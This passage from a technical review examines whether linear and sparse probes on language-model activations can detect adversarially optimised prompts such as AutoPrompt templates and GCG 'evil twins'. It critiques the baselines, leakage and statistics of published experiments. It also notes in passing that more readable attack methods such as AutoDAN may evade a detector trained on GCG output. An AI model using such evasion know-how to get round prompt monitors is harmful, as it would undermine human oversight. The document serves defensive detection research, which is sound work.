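Holding out whole tasks prevents a probe from relying on the subject matter of particular tasks, but it can still rely on clues that all the tasks share, such as the final token. The answer comes straight after the template, so human templates for many different tasks end in a word such as "of" or "in", whereas AutoPrompt's can end in a word like "rough". Kervadec and colleagues do not say which token positions their classifiers use, so it is hard to judge how much this clue could have helped.

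The two classes also produced different outputs. On OPT-1.3b, AutoPrompt's templates led to the right answer 46.1% of the time, compared with 28.8% for human templates, and the model's predictions were more confident after AutoPrompt's templates. Near the end of the network, where the answer is being computed, a probe might be detecting that the model has produced one.

Another possibility is that the probes respond to text that looks like computer code. Kervadec and colleagues identified units that one type of prompt often activated and the others rarely did, then looked for the words in Wikipedia that activated these units most strongly. In OPT-350m, the units typical of human templates responded to words such as "why", "really" and "noticed", while those typical of AutoPrompt's templates responded to words such as "handler", "iterator" and "json". This is weak evidence, because only four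 units in each model met the criteria for AutoPrompt, and in OPT-1.3b they responded to more ordinary words. It is still a good reason to include real code among the natural prompts when testing a detector, because a probe that relied on such units would flag harmless prompts containing code.

### The evil-twin result of 2025

Evil twins control for the difference in outputs much better, because the search optimises each one to produce outputs similar to those of a particular natural prompt. For each of their 17 open models and the children's-story model, Melamed and colleagues took the last token's residual-stream activations at each layer. They ranked the activations by how much their averages differed between the natural prompts and the twins, then trained logistic regressions on the highest-ranked ones. They report that the probes separated the two classes with high accuracy, even when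 the probes used only a small share of the activations. Accuracy was close to chance in two baseline comparisons, which tested natural prompts against other natural prompts and against random ones.

The result is more surprising at the last token than at other positions. The model predicts its next token from this position's final vector, and the search optimised for similar predictions. A linear classifier could still tell the prompts apart from their activations. This is possible because two vectors can differ in many directions that have little effect on the output.

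Melamed and colleagues show the accuracy only in plots, and neither their text nor George Washington University's web summary gives figures. They also do not describe the split between training and test prompts, the scaling or the penalty. In a footnote they promise to release the code and models openly on publication, and the code may record these choices.

The missing details could affect the chance level. If the researchers had kept every natural prompt after filtering the twins, the story model would have 5,000 natural prompts and 2,043 optimised ones, and labelling every prompt natural would give 71% accuracy. But Melamed and colleagues describe the data as pairs, which implies equal classes and a chance level of 50%.

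Even in the worst case, where the probes were trained and tested on the same prompts, overfitting could not easily explain high accuracy from very few activations. If all 3,072 activations were pure noise across the 1,248 prompts for Llama 3.2 3B, the single activation that best separated the classes would classify only about 54% of the prompts correctly. A probe that reads thousands of activations could score 100% on the same noise. The results from small sets of activations are therefore more trustworthy than those from large sets, and they make it likely that the difference between the classes is real.

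### Comparing the two designs

Each experiment has a control that the other lacks. The table lists what a probe might detect instead of optimisation.

| Possible clue | AutoPrompt templates (2023) | Evil twins (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Largely excluded, because the test tasks are new | Reduced by pairing, but the split is not described |
| Different outputs | Possible | Reduced by the limit on KL divergence |
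| Length | Reduced, because optimised templates have the average human length | Possible |
| Final token | Possible | Possible |
| Unusual text | Possible | Depends on the random-prompt baseline |

The 2023 split is better evidence that a probe can work on unfamiliar content. Pairing the evil twins with their originals does not show how a probe trained on one source of prompts performs on another. If the 2025 split was random, every test set contained instructions from the same three collections as the training set, and Wikipedia text from the same source.

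The evil twins give better evidence that the difference lies in how the model represents the prompt, not in what it is about to write. The control is imperfect, since a divergence of up to 10 still allows different outputs. The evil twins also cover many more models, from five families instead of one.

In both designs, the optimised strings used for training and testing come from the same search method, so a probe could learn features specific to that method. Melamed and colleagues say that two other methods, FLRT and AutoDAN, might produce different behaviour, and that extending their analysis to these would take more work. Both methods are designed to produce more readable attacks than GCG does, and a probe that had learned to recognise GCG's gibberish might miss these attacks.

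## How few activations the probe needs

The probes in both experiments separated the two classes while using only a small part of each layer. To find out how few activations are enough, researchers use a k-sparse probe, a linear probe with at most k non-zero weights. With k = 10, it uses at most ten of a layer's activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained such probes on seven Pythia models to look for more than 100 properties of text, such as whether it is in French or is Python code. Melamed and colleagues adapted the method to optimised prompts.

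A probe with so few weights has little capacity to memorise its training examples, and a researcher can see from its inputs which activations to examine. Choosing those inputs is hard. The children's-story model has 512 activations per layer, so there are about 288 billion ways to pick five from one layer.

### Ways to choose the activations

The simplest method is mean-difference ranking. For each activation j, it takes the average over the natural prompts and the average over the optimised prompts and measures the gap:

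Δⱼ = |mean of activation j, natural − mean of activation j, optimised|

The researcher selects the k activations with the largest gaps and trains a new logistic regression probe on them. Melamed and colleagues write the formula without the absolute value, which would put activations that are much higher for optimised prompts at the bottom of the ranking. They presumably ranked the gaps by absolute value.

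This ranking favours activations that vary a lot. Suppose activation A averages 50 for natural prompts and 60 for optimised ones, with a standard deviation of 100 within each class. Activation B averages 0.2 and 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A's gap is 20 times as large, so A ranks higher. But if both follow bell curves, the best cut-off on A alone is right only 52% of the time, compared with 84% for B. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation fixes this, but the formula Melamed and colleagues give has no such step. If they ranked the raw activations, some of the top-ranked ones may have been like A, and a better ranking could have reached the same accuracy with fewer activations.

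Mean-difference ranking also considers each activation separately. If ten activations contain the same information, they may take all ten places, and an activation that helps only in combination with another is left out. For example, one activation might equal a useful signal plus noise, while a second contains only that noise. The second is left out because it has the same average in both classes, even though subtracting it from the first would remove the noise.

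The other methods described by Gurnee and colleagues take combinations into account:

- **L1 selection** trains a probe on the whole layer with an L1 penalty, keeps the k activations with the largest weights and trains a new probe on those.
- **Adaptive thresholding** works downwards in stages. It trains a probe on a large set, drops the activations with the smallest weights, retrains on the rest and repeats. One run gives a probe for every size along the way, for example from 256 activations down to one.
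- **Optimal sparse probing** uses an exact search algorithm to find the best possible set of k activations and prove that no other set fits the training data better. This is feasible only for small k.

To save time, Gurnee and colleagues shortlisted activations by mean difference before using either of the last two methods. The proof of optimality therefore covers only the shortlisted activations, and the noise-only activation in the example above would probably not have been among them. They recommend mean difference when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for comparing many values of k, and optimal sparse probing when a formal guarantee is necessary.

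Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared L1 selection with mean difference on Pythia-70M in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences from a simple grammar, labelled them for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and measured how closely each probe's output correlated with the labels. L1 selection did better at small k, and mean difference generally overtook it between k = 5 and k = 10. One possible reason is that selecting activations that duplicate each other does more harm when k is small. At larger k, duplicates matter less, and an L1 penalty tends to choose rather arbitrarily among correlated activations.

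The crossover may come at a different point for optimised prompts, because the test used ordinary sentences, a small model, and k-sparse probes that mainly took their inputs from sparse autoencoders. These networks re-express a layer's activations as a longer list of values, most of them zero. Both methods need little enough compute to run side by side.

### How many activations the two experiments used

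The L1 penalty in the AutoPrompt experiment set an average of 99.5% of the probes' weights to zero for OPT-350m and 99.6% for OPT-1.3b. OPT-350m has 4,096 feed-forward units per layer and OPT-1.3b has 8,192, so the probes used about 20 and 33 units per layer.

The number of units varied a good deal between probes. Kervadec and colleagues give standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points, or about 8 and 33 units. For OPT-1.3b the standard deviation is as large as the average, so some probes must have used well over 33 units. The averages also include the comparisons with directly optimised vectors, which were generally easier, so telling AutoPrompt's templates from human ones may have taken more units than the average.

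The probes may not need as many as 20 and 33 units. Kervadec and colleagues used the same penalty strength, 0.01, throughout. A stronger penalty would have left fewer units, perhaps with little loss of accuracy.

Melamed and colleagues varied the number of activations and report high accuracy even for their sparsest probes. Their models differ so much in width that counts are more informative than percentages. One per cent of a layer is about 5 activations in the children's-story model, 20 in Pythia-1.4B and 31 in Llama 3.2 3B. These are residual-stream activations, so the counts are not directly comparable with the counts of feed-forward units in the AutoPrompt experiment.

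Some properties of a text take many more activations to detect than the difference between natural and optimised prompts. When Gurnee and colleagues tried to distinguish false statements from true ones, sparse probes did poorly. Accuracy kept rising until the probe used about 1,024 activations, where it reached 90% at the best layer. They suspect that even this probe detected something like confusion at an unexpected ending rather than falsehood.

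### Selection leakage

If the test prompts help to choose the activations, a probe can appear to work on pure noise.

Suppose a layer has 2,048 activations that are independent of one another and unrelated to the prompt's class. Each has a standard deviation of 1, and there are 100 prompts per class. For any one activation, the gap between the class averages varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.14. The largest of the 2,048 gaps will typically be about 3.6 times that, or 0.5. A cut-off halfway between the two averages for that activation would classify about 60% of the 200 prompts correctly, but only 50% of new prompts.

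The error grows with k. In the same example, a probe that combines the ten highest-ranked activations would score about 76% on the prompts used to rank them. Holding back half the prompts for testing doesn't help much if the researcher has already used them to rank the activations. Ranking on all 200 prompts, training the ten-activation probe on 100 and testing it on the other 100 would still give about 70%. Ranking on only the 100 training prompts gives the correct accuracy, 50%.

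This precaution matters more with optimal sparse probing, because a search through billions of combinations can easily find one that fits by chance. A researcher who tries many values of k should choose among them on a third set of prompts, as with layers.

The AutoPrompt probes avoid this kind of leakage because the L1 penalty selected units during training and the test prompts came from different tasks. Melamed and colleagues do not say whether they ranked the activations on the training prompts alone, but leakage probably had little effect on their sparsest probes. With as many prompts and activations as they had for Llama 3.2 3B, a probe using ten activations chosen from noise would score only about 61%, even if the ranking, training and testing all used the same prompts. A probe using 100 would score about 76%, so leakage is more of a concern for the larger sets.

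The near-chance accuracy in their comparison of natural prompts with other natural prompts offers further reassurance, because bad leakage should have raised it too.

### What a sparse signal shows

If a probe is highly accurate using only a few activations, those activations differ strongly between the classes, but the model does not necessarily have a dedicated detector for optimised prompts.

Gurnee and colleagues found single feed-forward units in Pythia's early layers that almost perfectly separated a compound such as "social security" from phrases with only one of the two words. On a much wider range of text, the same units responded to many unrelated phrases. Another unit picked out the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. Yet less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. Headings were so rare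 among the randomly chosen negative examples that they barely affected the score. Similarly, a unit that separates evil twins from instructions and Wikipedia text might also respond to source code or a badly scanned document.

A small set of units can also detect a combination of simpler properties. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of living female footballers. No single unit would identify them well, but a probe with k = 3 could use separate units for being alive, being female and playing football. "Optimised" could be a similar combination of rare words, missing grammar and an odd ending.

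Recent work suggests that individual feed-forward units may be easier to interpret than researchers once thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these units describe a model's workings as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most units have one main job. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata examined a random sample of 500 units in GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. In 2023 Cammarata had managed to interpret only 1.7% of that model's units.

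For the larger Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's preliminary estimate is about 90%, counting a unit's positive and negative values separately. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the definition of a single meaning is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Even if Cammarata is right, a unit chosen by a probe could have a single meaning unrelated to optimisation. For example, in the AutoPrompt experiment, several units in OPT-350m responded to programming terms.

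A sparse probe can leave out activations that also carry the signal. If two activations contain the same information, a probe that uses one gains little from adding the other. Gurnee and colleagues suggest finding the rest by iterative pruning, which means removing the chosen activations, selecting a new set from those that remain, and repeating. If accuracy is still high after several rounds, the difference between the classes is spread widely through the layer.

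The number of activations needed may also depend on the layer and the model. Gurnee and colleagues found signs that roughly the first quarter of Pythia's layers represent many more properties per unit than later layers do, so a probe there may have to combine more units. Larger models represented properties more sparsely on average, but not in every case. The number of units needed to detect programming languages fell as models grew, while the number for parts of speech changed little. There is therefore no firm basis for predicting whether a much larger model would need fewer activations to separate optimised prompts from natural ones.

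### Comparison with random activations

To test whether a probe's k activations are special, a researcher can train a second probe on k activations drawn at random from the same layer and compare the two probes' accuracy. The first probe's accuracy at one value of k is not enough to tell.

Take two imaginary layers, each with 2,048 independent activations. In one, the signal is spread out, and every activation differs between the classes by 0.3 standard deviations. In the other, it is concentrated. One activation differs by 3 standard deviations and the others do not differ at all. With ideal weights, the probes would score as follows on new prompts:

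| k | Spread signal, any choice | Concentrated signal, best choice | Concentrated signal, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 93% | 50% |
| 10 | 68% | 93% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 93% | 52% |

The two layers give the same result with 100 well-chosen activations. They differ only when k is smaller or the activations are chosen at random. In a real layer, accuracy would rise more slowly for a spread signal, because activations carry some of the same information.

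Comparison with random activations matters especially for the evil-twin probes because they use the residual stream, where theory gives no reason to expect a sparse signal. The only exception Gurnee and colleagues allow is that quirks of the training process might produce one. When Mueller and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B, probes on most types of sparse autoencoder levelled off at around ten inputs, while probes on the residual stream needed more. Yet the evil-twin probes worked with few activations. Either a few particular activations separate the two classes, or the classes differ so much overall that almost any few would do. Probes on random activations would score poorly in the first case and well in the second, but Melamed and colleagues do not report the accuracy of such probes.

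Another test is to rotate the axes at random before choosing the activations. In the layer with the concentrated signal, a rotation would spread the difference over all 2,048 axes, and the best single axis would classify only about 55% of prompts correctly. If a real probe did equally well before and after rotation, the original axes would have no special importance. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test on feed-forward units with the compound words and five random sets of axes. The 50 best units were more accurate than the 50 best random axes, which is evidence that the individual units are meaningful.

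### Separating the ranking from the classifier

A sparse probe may do badly because the ranking picked poor activations or because the classifier used good ones poorly. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) tested these two explanations separately in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They tried to predict grammatical properties such as tense and gender from the 768 activations in each of three layers of a multilingual model. The tests covered nine languages and 156 combinations of language, property and layer.

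They used two classifiers, a linear one and one that assumes each activation follows a bell curve. They paired each with seven rankings of the activations: one from each classifier, one based on mean differences, the reverse of each of these three, and a random order. In just under half of the 156 cases, the results were as expected, with every original ranking doing better than the random order and every reversed ranking doing worse.

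In the remaining cases, the choice of classifier could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the bell-curve classifier did better with random or reversed rankings than the linear classifier did with its own best ranking, and sometimes the opposite happened. For small k, the linear classifier was more accurate with the bell-curve classifier's ranking than with its own. Mean difference gave decent results but usually did worse than the other two rankings.

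A fair comparison of rankings therefore has to use the same classifier throughout. A researcher could train the same logistic regression for optimised prompts on activations chosen by mean difference, by L1 selection and at random, and on the lowest-ranked activations. If the classifier does almost as well with the lowest-ranked activations as with the highest-ranked, the ranking has added little.

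Antverg and Belinkov also checked whether their classifiers were memorising words, by giving each word a fixed random label and measuring how well the classifiers learned these labels. A classifier's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. The bell-curve classifier had lower selectivity than the linear one once k was large enough, so part of its success came from memorising. For optimised prompts, a researcher could assign the random labels to final tokens instead. A probe that learns these labels nearly as well as the real ones has enough capacity to memorise how prompts end.

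It is also useful to know whether the ranking is stable. Antverg and Belinkov used mean differences to rank activations for grammatical number in Spanish and in French. The top 100 for each language had 70 activations in common, against 13 expected by chance. A researcher could make the same comparison between rankings from two halves of the training prompts. In a layer of 512 activations, two unrelated lists of ten would share 0.2 on average. If the two lists have little in common but both give accurate probes, many different activations are useful for detecting adversarial prompts.

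A good report of a sparse probe would give test accuracy at each layer for several values of k, the number of activations the probe uses, such as 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, along with the accuracy of a probe that uses the whole layer. For each layer and k, it would also give the average and spread of accuracy for perhaps 20 random sets of k activations, with the same classifier, penalty and split of prompts.

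## What random-prompt baselines can and cannot show

Random prompts can help show whether a probe detects optimisation or only strange text, because they are strange but unoptimised. Random activations help show something different, whether the probe needs the particular activations it uses.

Melamed and colleagues trained probes that separated natural prompts from evil twins with high accuracy. As baselines, they also trained probes to separate natural prompts from other natural prompts and from randomly generated ones. They describe the accuracy of both baselines as "near-random" and conclude that optimised prompts have distinct representations inside the model.

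Taken at face value, these results support a strong version of that conclusion. Random strings and evil twins are both gibberish, so a probe that responded to gibberish would pick out both. If probes can pick out only the evil twins, the difference must come from the search rather than the outputs, which are nearly the same for both prompts in a pair. Such a detector would be very useful because it could ignore typing errors and corrupted files and flag only optimised prompts.

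The argument depends on what the random prompts were, and Melamed and colleagues do not say how they generated them.

### Natural prompts against other natural prompts

Near-chance accuracy in this comparison is evidence against leakage and overfitting if the baseline used the same steps as the main comparison and a similar number of prompts.

This baseline cannot show whether a probe relies on a feature that separates all the evil twins from all the natural prompts, such as length, final tokens or rare words. Two groups of natural prompts would not differ in these features, so the baseline would stay at 50% even if the probe used them to detect the twins.

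The result also depends on how Melamed and colleagues formed the two groups. A probe could easily separate Wikipedia passages from instructions, although both are natural text. Near-chance accuracy suggests that they mixed their sources evenly across the groups.

### Natural prompts against random prompts

The most obvious way to make a random prompt is to draw each token uniformly at random from the vocabulary. A probe should easily distinguish such prompts from natural ones.

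A probe should be able to score well using the final token alone. A prompt whose tokens are drawn uniformly at random from the children's-story model's vocabulary ends in a full stop about once in 46,137 times. If 80% of natural prompts end in one, a probe that relied only on the full stop would classify 80% of the natural prompts and almost all the random ones correctly, or 90% overall.

Probes can also detect much milder damage to a text. Wang and colleagues inserted, deleted or shuffled a few words in ordinary sentences and tested two of the models in the evil-twin experiment, the base versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained one set of probes only on a grammar benchmark, with pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". Without any randomly damaged sentences in their training data, these probes scored the intact sentence above its damaged copy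 99% of the time. When the intact and damaged sentences were chosen independently, the probes scored the intact one higher 97% of the time. Most of the sentences ended in punctuation, so the last token itself revealed little about whether a sentence was damaged.

Twenty tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary are much further from ordinary language than a sentence with up to five stray words. Needing only a few activations does not explain the difference either, because Wang and colleagues' sparse probes for grammaticality also worked with about ten activations chosen from across all layers.

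Last-token activations also contain information about how probable a text is. Wang and colleagues used a linear formula to predict the average log-probability of a sentence's tokens from these activations, and it accounted for 59% of the variation in Llama 3.2 1B and 68% in Gemma 2 2B. Uniformly random strings are extremely improbable, so this information should help a probe detect them, although the formula may be less accurate for strings so unlike ordinary sentences.

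Older evidence on single words supports this. *Signal in Noise* (2022) describes a linear classifier that separated real words from random strings of letters with 98.9% accuracy, using the vectors a character-based language model assigns to them. When it had to label 20,000 invented words that looked like English as real or random, it labelled 64% as real. How the random text is made can therefore change the result greatly.

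None of these experiments used whole prompts of uniformly random tokens, and Kervadec and colleagues included no random strings in their AutoPrompt experiment. Together, though, the experiments make near-chance accuracy on such prompts hard to believe without a direct test.

### What "random" could have meant

"Random" has more than one meaning in research on prompts. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Strings from the Library of Babel*, use it for tokens drawn from the vocabulary, but also for phrases sampled from a language model, which are usually readable. The evil-twin baseline could have used either, and there are other possibilities:

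| Possible reading | What near-chance accuracy would mean |
|---|---|
| Tokens drawn evenly from the vocabulary, with a new probe trained on them | The model represents noise much like natural text, but not evil twins |
| Natural prompts picked at random | The comparison repeats the natural baseline and does not test gibberish |
| Phrases sampled from a language model | Text written by a model resembles text written by people, and the comparison does not test gibberish |
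| Random tokens, with activations chosen to separate natural from optimised prompts | Those activations barely respond to random tokens, but others in the layer might |
| Random tokens, tested with the evil-twin probe and no retraining | The probe labels most random strings natural, so it does not simply detect gibberish |

These are only possibilities. Uniform tokens with a new probe would best support the strong conclusion but fit the other evidence worst. Randomly picked natural prompts would easily explain the accuracy, but Melamed and colleagues write of "randomly generated" prompts, which suggests that they made new ones. Sampled phrases fit both the wording and the accuracy.

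Reusing activations or a trained probe makes the result only slightly easier to explain. If an activation separates evil twins from natural prompts because of their final tokens, it should also respond to random final tokens.

George Washington University's web summary describes the main probing result but not the random baseline. The code that Melamed and colleagues promised to release could show how they drew the random prompts. Rerunning the comparison would also help and would be quick, because random strings don't require a search. If a new probe scored close to 100% on uniformly random prompts, the published baseline must have used a different kind of prompt or a different procedure.

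### Optimised prompts against random prompts

Melamed and colleagues do not report a direct comparison of optimised and random prompts. This comparison matters most because both kinds are gibberish, but only the optimised prompts come from a search.

Their published results imply what it should show. Take a probe that separates natural prompts from evil twins, and let N, R and O be the shares of natural, random and optimised prompts that it labels natural. If someone used the same probe to separate equal numbers of natural and random prompts, its accuracy would be

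½ + ½(N − R)

Suppose no linear probe can tell natural from random prompts with more than 55% accuracy. Then the share of prompts a probe labels natural can be at most 10 percentage points higher for natural prompts than for random ones. If the evil-twin probe labels 95% of natural prompts natural, it must label at least 85% of random prompts natural. If it also labels 5% of optimised prompts natural, it would separate random from optimised prompts with an accuracy of at least (85% + 95%) / 2 = 90%.

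The percentages are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever the probes use the same activations. If uniformly random prompts are almost inseparable from natural ones, they must be easy to separate from optimised ones. Accuracy near 50% at separating random from optimised prompts would mean that one of the comparisons was flawed.

The next table shows how to interpret the four comparisons together, assuming that the random prompts consist of uniformly random tokens and that each comparison uses a new probe trained on the whole layer.

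| Natural vs natural | Natural vs optimised | Natural vs random | Optimised vs random | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | High | Chance | High | Optimised prompts differ from both other classes, as the strong conclusion requires |
| Chance | High | High | Chance | The probe detects gibberish |
| Chance | High | High | High | Optimised prompts are unlike natural text and also unlike uniform noise, for reasons that need further tests |
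| Chance | High | Chance | Chance | The results contradict one another, so at least one comparison has a fault |
| High | Any | Any | Any | The procedure leaks information, or the natural groups differ in some way |

The third row seems most likely. Natural and random prompts should be easy to separate, for the reasons above, and optimised prompts probably differ from uniform noise. For example, Rakotonirina and colleagues found that the last token of an optimised prompt often forms a common pair with the first token of the output, which a token drawn at random would rarely do.

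A researcher should also run the evil-twin probe on random prompts without retraining it and report what percentage it flags as optimised. If the probe flags 95% of them, it is useless for distinguishing optimised prompts from random ones, even if a new probe could separate the two.

### Random strings that work as prompts

Random prompts can be effective. Lu and colleagues studied separators, the short pieces of text between a question and its answer, such as "Answer:" in "This is a good movie. Answer: positive". For each task, they generated 160 replacement separators from tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and kept the one that did best on 64 labelled examples.

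Across nine classification tasks, accuracy on new examples was on average about 10% higher, in relative terms, with the selected strings than with "Answer:". GPT-2 XL, for instance, sorted news articles into four categories with 69.3% accuracy using the selected strings and 46.5% using "Answer:". One selected string was `Alc messenger SYSTEM precipitation`.

Many random strings did well even without selection. On the news task, the chance that a random string would beat "Answer:" ranged from 21% for Llama 2 Chat to 71% for GPT-2 XL, partly because "Answer:" worked poorly for some models. The strings also followed a readable article and a worked example, so most of the prompt was natural text.

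A string drawn once is a random prompt, but the best of 160 such strings counts as optimised because it was chosen by a search, though a crude one. All 160 came from the same distribution, so the winner's tokens need not look different from the others'. A probe might therefore be unable to tell the winner from the rest, but this would not mean that it had failed to detect what GCG does. GCG makes up to 500 rounds of selection in the evil-twin procedure, which gives it far more opportunity to leave traces.

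Researchers should draw the strings for a random baseline without regard to how they affect the model. Discarding strings that give odd outputs, or keeping those that work well, would make the random class partly optimised.

Small tests can also make selection look more effective than it is. On maths word problems, the random strings averaged 37.8%, about the same as "Let's think step by step" at 38.3%, and the best string from each set of 160 averaged 47.3%. The scores for each run are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that each string was tested on only 64 problems. With so few problems, picking the highest of 160 scores could produce a gain of that size by luck.

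### Matching random prompts to optimised ones

Uniformly random strings differ from optimised prompts in word frequency, final tokens and probably many other ways. Better controls remove these differences one at a time.

A researcher can match token frequencies by pooling all the tokens from the optimised training prompts and drawing random strings from the pool. The two classes will then contain rare tokens about equally often. If a probe can still separate them, it is detecting something about which tokens occur together or in what order.

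Shuffling each optimised prompt is a stricter test because the shuffled copy has the same tokens and length. Keeping the last token in place removes the final token as a clue, and still leaves about 10¹⁷ possible orders for a 20-token prompt. Ishibashi and others, cited by Melamed and colleagues, found that prompts made with AutoPrompt are very sensitive to token order, so most shuffles should ruin the effect. The researcher can check this by measuring the KL divergence of each shuffled copy from the natural prompt. If the probe flags the ruined copies as often as the originals, it is detecting their vocabulary, or unnatural text in general, rather than whether the prompt works.

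The shuffled tokens should go into the model without being turned back into text first. Otherwise the tokeniser may split the text differently, for example by merging "or" and "n" into "orn", and the shuffled copy will no longer have the same tokens.

Each random string can also end with the last token of an optimised prompt, with its other tokens drawn from the pool. This removes the advantage that a probe gets from the final tokens that the search selects. Because that selection is a real product of optimisation, accuracy is worth reporting both with and without the match.

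The search also produces prompts that can serve as controls. A researcher can save the prompt after, say, 0, 10, 50, 100 and 500 steps of GCG and run the probe on each version. If the probe's score rises as the KL divergence falls, the probe may be tracking how well the prompt works. If the score is already high at step 0, the probe is detecting the starting gibberish. Prompts from failed searches help to separate these explanations further, because they have been through many steps without becoming good twins.

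However, later versions have also had more tokens replaced. To control for this, a researcher could run a sham search that uses the same gradient shortlist but keeps a random candidate at each step instead of the one with the lowest loss. The result would have a similar number of replacements and similar kinds of tokens but be much less optimised, since much of GCG's power seems to come from selecting candidates by loss.

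One could also run the full search on an untrained model, whose weights are still random. Kervadec and colleagues ran AutoPrompt on three untrained copies of OPT-1.3b, and the resulting prompts had 0% accuracy in nearly all cases. A probe on the trained model should not treat such strings as effective prompts. They are an imperfect control, because a search on an untrained model may favour different tokens. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) randomised only a model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens, and AutoPrompt still found prompts that gave some correct answers, so randomising part of a model may leave enough for a search to exploit.

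Shuffled copies and earlier versions of a prompt should be in the same split (training or test) as the prompt itself.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Random prompts test what the probe detects. Random labels test how well it could do without detecting anything of interest.

Shuffling all the labels, as described earlier, should bring accuracy down to chance. One shuffle is not enough, because its result also varies by luck. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used ten on a task with a 50% baseline, and average accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the probes with the true labels scored at least 99.97%. Ten are still too few for a formal test, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. With 99 shuffles it is 0.01. Evil twins come in pairs, so each shuffle should swap the labels within a randomly chosen half of the pairs, which keeps one label of each kind in every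 pair.

Shuffling in this way breaks every link between prompts and labels, including links that come from the final token. It can reveal leakage, but not how much of the probe's accuracy depends on that token.

Control tasks, such as the fixed random word labels that Antverg and Belinkov used, can help with this. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the method, using random parts of speech as labels. With activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The linear probe memorised fewer of the random labels than the network did, but still a large share of them.

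Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. A detector of optimised prompts might likewise depend less on final tokens at a layer where its accuracy is slightly lower.

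Applying the method to final tokens takes some care. If 80% of natural prompts end in a full stop, those prompts will all get the same random label, and a probe could score well by always guessing it.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows a better way to design a baseline. Its probes predicted whether a hidden state copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help the model recover an answer. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes they examined beat their controls.

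For optimised prompts, the researcher would shuffle labels among prompts with the same final token. Suppose 1,000 prompts end in a full stop, of which 800 are natural and 200 optimised. The shuffle keeps those totals but assigns the labels at random, so a probe that uses only the final token would do as well as before. If the control probe scores 80% and the original probe 95%, the other 15 points must come from something else, such as the earlier tokens or the prompt's length. The researcher would have to leave out any prompt whose final token is unique, because its label cannot move.

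*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection to control tasks. Its proposed method scored 74% on randomly assigned parts of speech, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones, although other tests suggested that the method learned very little. The paper's explanation is that activations may still contain the information needed to predict random labels. If the activations identify each word, a probe may easily learn the word's random label. A high score on a control task can therefore reflect the activations as much as the probe's capacity to memorise. This matters less for final tokens, because the aim is to find out how much of the detector's accuracy could come from the token's identity, whatever the reason.

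### How far chance results scatter

A probe that guesses will rarely score exactly 50%. If it guesses independently on n test prompts, the standard deviation of its accuracy is √(0.25/n). With 400 prompts this is 2.5 percentage points, and 95% of results will fall within about two standard deviations of 50%:

| Test prompts | 95% range for guessing |
|---|---|
| 200 | 43% to 57% |
| 400 | 45% to 55% |
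| 1,000 | 47% to 53% |
| 4,000 | 48% to 52% |

Melamed and colleagues do not state the size of their test sets. If they held out a fifth of the 624 pairs for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, the test set would have about 250 prompts, and guessing could give an accuracy anywhere from 44% to 56%.

"Near-random" results are therefore compatible with a weak signal. On a test set of 400 prompts, a probe with a true accuracy of 55% would, about half the time, score within the range expected from guessing. A researcher would need about 780 test prompts for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from guessing. A weak signal still wouldn't explain near-random results if the random prompts were uniform tokens, since probes should separate those from natural text with an accuracy far above 55%.

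Plots with many points also need an allowance for chance. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so testing five sizes of probe at each layer gives 130 results. If the probes were only guessing, about six or seven results would fall outside the 95% range. These would tend to cluster, because neighbouring layers share much of the same residual stream and all the probes are tested on the same prompts. To judge the highest point on such a plot, a researcher can repeat the entire procedure with 99 sets of shuffled labels and record the highest accuracy from each. The real maximum is convincing only if it exceeds nearly all of these.

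## Whether simpler text statistics detect the same prompts

A probe needs a model's activations, but a simpler detector could use only the text, perhaps with the probabilities that a model gives to each token. Optimised prompts use rarer tokens than natural ones, and such a detector could use this difference to identify them. If it does as well as a probe, the probe's accuracy is poor evidence that the model represents optimised prompts in a special way, and a company screening prompts might not need the probe. Melamed and colleagues tried their probes on several sets of prompts but do not describe a comparison with a text-only detector.

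### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, the formula is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where P is the probability that the model gives to token xᵢ after the tokens before it. Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens.

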